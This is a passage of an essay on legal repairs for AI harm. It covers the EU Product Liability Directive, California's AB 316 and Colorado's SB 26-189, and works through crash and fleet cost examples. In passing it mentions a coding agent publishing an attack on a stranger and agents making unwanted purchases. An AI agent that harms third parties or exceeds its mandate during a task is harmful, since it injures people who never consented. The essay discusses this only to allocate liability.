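A rewritten presumption could make the company explain the stop or lose on that point. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has provisions that a legislature could copy into negligence law. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and can ask for the claimant's evidence, such as dashcam footage.

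The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that has deleted its log might argue that it has nothing to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, addresses this in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to keep logs and test results for six years. If a developer couldn't produce the relevant records, a court could infer that they were unfavourable.

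The main objection is that a company might pay to settle weak claims because explaining every stop costs more. The burden can also fall on the wrong company. A hospital that buys a scheduling agent may never see the agent's detailed logs because the supplier keeps them, so the duty should fall on whichever company holds the logs.

### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the law as section 1714.46. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

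This repair is simple. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. Its example of a defendant who tried was Air Canada, which lost. The committee also pointed out that claimants must still prove every part of their case.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). The final text lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

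A robotaxi company therefore can't argue that its car decided by itself to brake, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen it braking for that shadow. For a system that learns, these are nearly the same argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that such systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and the law itself leaves that problem to the courts. The law is still worth having because it has almost no downside and rules out a bad argument early. It also applies to private users, so someone whose coding agent publishes an attack on a stranger can't simply blame the agent.

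The model bill would go further and bar the defence that an AI model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". A legislature that adopts this wording moves much of the way from negligence to strict liability.

### Dividing fault by statute

In May 2026 Colorado enacted *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) to replace a broader AI law from 2024. The new law drops the earlier duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Under section 6-1-1707, which covers only lawsuits alleging unlawful discrimination, courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer.

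Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $50,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer of its hiring software 30%. The developer owes $15,000. The statute voids any contract term that would make the employer pay that share, but the developer can still buy insurance. If the employer had used the software in a way that the developer had not intended, advertised, configured, documented or contracted for, the developer would owe nothing under this section.

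The statute makes each company's liability easier to predict and stops a powerful developer from shifting its share to a small customer. It doesn't let a court assign part of the fault to the applicant unless existing law already allows that. But it helps only after the applicant has proved discrimination. It also creates no new joint and several liability, so if the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $15,000. The researchers who ran the mock-juror experiment would have the developer pay the whole award. Developers may also respond to the statute by describing the intended uses of their products very narrowly. The statute limits this by counting advertising as well as documentation, so a developer can't market a tool to recruiters and then rely on a manual that says it is only for research.

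### Liability without fault

Under the EU directive, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. "Product" includes software, and a company that sells an AI agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The court must consider any recall, so a recall like Zoox's would be evidence of a defect. The company also remains liable for defects it introduces through software updates.

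A company can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is harder than proving that its own engineers tested carefully. Countries can depart from this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to put it into national law. Less than four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

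The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover money lost without such damage. Its example is JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who hand their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses. The directive would give nothing to the woman whose agent bought a ticket to Costa Rica, or to the two customers in *Quoine* who bought ether at 250 times the market price.

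Another gap is harm that a system does during testing, before anyone sells it or puts it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the argument over who should be responsible for such harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted those rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook, but the Act regulates companies and gives victims no right to compensation.

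The American model bill is less strict than it looks. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, with joint and several liability along the supply chain. But courts would still apply a state's existing tests for defects, and the usual American test for a defective design depends on whether a safer one was reasonably available. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article that criticises a related rule, under which a product malfunctions only if it departs from its own design. Under that rule, software that brakes for shadows in every car that runs it has not malfunctioned. The model bill might not cover that software anyway, because it excludes models built for one well-defined task in a constrained environment.

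### One crash under three repairs

A self-driving car brakes for a shadow, and a driver who was following too closely hits it and suffers a $50,000 injury. The same company makes and runs the car. Suppose that whenever both sides share responsibility, the court assigns 40% to the driver and 60% to the company. The table shows what the company pays the driver under each rule. The strict rule, like the directive, allows a reduction for the victim's own fault. Under both the strict rule and the rewritten presumption, a missing log counts against the company.

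| What the court learns | Keep the rule, admit the log | Company must explain the stop | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop was needless, and the company had ignored earlier ones | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The stop was needless, but the company had tested carefully | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| There is no log | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| A child was in the road after all | $0 | $0 | $0 |

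The three repairs differ only when the log is missing or the company was careful. In the second row, the court has to weigh a driver's carelessness against a defect that was nobody's fault. The directive gives no formula for this, and a court could reduce the $30,000 further or refuse compensation.

The effect on behaviour is easier to see across a fleet. Suppose a company's cars have 100 crashes like this a year, with total losses of $5 million, and a $2 million software fix would prevent them all. Not making the fix is careless by Learned Hand's inequality. But if only 30 of the drivers get the log, the company pays $900,000 under the first repair, so it saves money by doing nothing. That repair mainly gives drivers a reason to keep their distance and buy dashcams. Under either of the other repairs, the company pays $3 million if it does nothing, so it saves money by buying the fix.

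If the fix costs $10 million instead, a company that doesn't buy it is not careless, and under the first two repairs it pays nothing if it can prove this. Under strict liability it pays $3 million a year and still doesn't buy the fix, but it has a reason to look for a cheaper one that no court would have known to demand. The drivers bear $20,000 each, so they still have a reason to hang back. A strict rule without the reduction would remove much of that reason.

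A passenger in the self-driving car would do better than the driver behind. Under the directive, the company could not reduce her compensation on the ground that a third party was also to blame, so she could collect her whole loss from the company. The company could then claim against the driver behind if national law allowed it.

### Whether a careful company should pay

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues for strict liability on the ground that even a careful company wrongs the person its machine injures, whereas economists usually defend it by its effect on incentives. People avoid hurting each other by noticing who is nearby, guessing what they will do and adjusting in time. On this view, tort law requires everyone to give others that kind of attention, and someone who hands a task to something incapable of it, such as dynamite or an algorithm, has refused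 to give it, even if the choice was sensible and the risk low. The article therefore recommends keeping negligence where AI assists a person who stays in control, as in a car with driver assistance, and applying strict liability where AI replaces the person.

The argument explains why the people in the traffic jam might feel wronged by the truck that drove into them, however good the truck company's record. It is less convincing about attention itself, because a driver who is thinking about dinner gives little attention to the cyclist beside him, and software that tracks her ten times a second may protect her better. Assisting is also hard to distinguish from replacing in the cases where people most need the distinction, such as when a car hands over control two seconds before a crash.

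Abbott objects that strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose human drivers cause four crashes per million miles and are careless in three, so under negligence they pay for three. A machine that causes 3.5 crashes is safer, but under strict liability its operator pays for all 3.5. The objection is therefore serious for machines that are only slightly safer than people, but weak for a fleet like Waymo's, which crashes so much less often that it would probably pay less even under strict liability.

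Another article summarised by the American Law Institute argues that theorists who favour strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. A victim's own health insurer can often pay without asking who caused the injury, whereas a liability insurer usually needs to know. This weakens the case for strict liability where most victims have good insurance of their own.

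### Making the machine easier to predict

The remaining repair is to keep the fault rule and change the machine so that it behaves as the rule assumes. If self-driving cars almost never brake without a visible reason, presuming the following driver at fault in a rear-end collision is as sound for them as for human-driven cars. Zoox's software update was a small step of this kind. Unlike the other repairs, this one directly prevents losses instead of shifting them between parties.

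A badly chosen rule could be dangerous. Suppose a regulator capped braking at 4 m/s² to spare following drivers from violent stops. A car whose software reacts in half a second would need 29 m to stop from 30 mph, compared with 18 m without the cap. If a child stepped out 25 m ahead, the capped car would hit the child at about 13 mph. The regulator should limit needless braking rather than hard braking, and check the limit against fleet logs.

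Predictable behaviour is easier to require when waiting causes no loss. An exchange can refuse trades at ten times the market price until a person confirms them, and a shopping agent can ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket. For the trading firm that never monitored its program, a requirement like this is more useful than any of the repairs based on evidence, because the firm had no knowledge that evidence could reveal.

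### One rule or several

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey think the hardest question is whether all AI losses should come under one rule. Over several centuries, tort law has moved from many special rules towards one general standard of care. They would partly reverse that for AI, using negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the application and the harm. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, all of it as a service, or all of it as immune. They are not pessimistic about existing law, because many of its tests, including reasonable conduct and defective design, don't depend on anyone's state of mind. A court can apply those tests without knowing how the software reached its decision.

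Dickinson argues for general standards. A legislature that writes rules for a new technology has to guess how the technology will develop, and the largest companies have the most influence over the rules. Agencies then struggle to update them, while a standard such as reasonable care needs no update. Colorado replaced its AI law within two years, which gives his argument some support. Special rules also create disputes about which one applies, since the same general-purpose agent might both rank a hospital's patients and order its supplies.

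The American Law Institute has been working on the question since 2024. Its reporters, Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan, are drafting principles instead of the Institute's usual restatement because there are too few decided cases to restate. The project is unfinished and covers only bodily injury and property damage, so even when complete it will not cover disputes over a chatbot's discount or a trading program's windfall.

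Legislatures should probably keep negligence as the default and make exceptions for particular kinds of loss, such as physical injury, rather than for AI in general. The EU directive already does this. A rule tied to the loss will also go out of date more slowly than one tied to a definition of AI, because what counts as a broken leg won't change in the next ten years.

### Signs that a repair has gone wrong

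A repair that makes companies pay more may encourage drivers to follow robotaxis more closely or cut in front of them, and pedestrians to step out more often. Rear-facing sensors record following distances, so a regulator could check whether the gaps behind robotaxis shrink after the law changes. If the gaps do shrink, courts are probably reducing damages too little for the victim's own fault.

Logs may also start to go missing. Some will be lost through no one's misconduct, because a violent crash can destroy a recorder. But if, among crashes of similar severity, 2% of logs are missing when the other driver was plainly to blame and 15% when the company might have been, the penalty for losing a log is too small. The retention period matters too. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for three years, but under the EU directive a victim has three years to sue from the day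 he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company that kept records only as long as Colorado requires could lawfully delete the evidence before such a claim arrived.

Blame may also fall on the nearest human, such as a safety driver, a nurse or a clerk who approves the software's recommendations. A company has a reason to add such a person if the law treats human approval as a defence. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review guards against this by requiring that the reviewer have training, access to the evidence and the authority to overrule the system, and not simply default to its output. The model bill similarly gives a developer little credit for an override that nobody could use in practice. A court can test whether review was meaningful by looking at the reviewer's workload and how often she rejected a recommendation. If a clerk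 approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and if she has also rejected only two in a year, her role was probably to take the blame.
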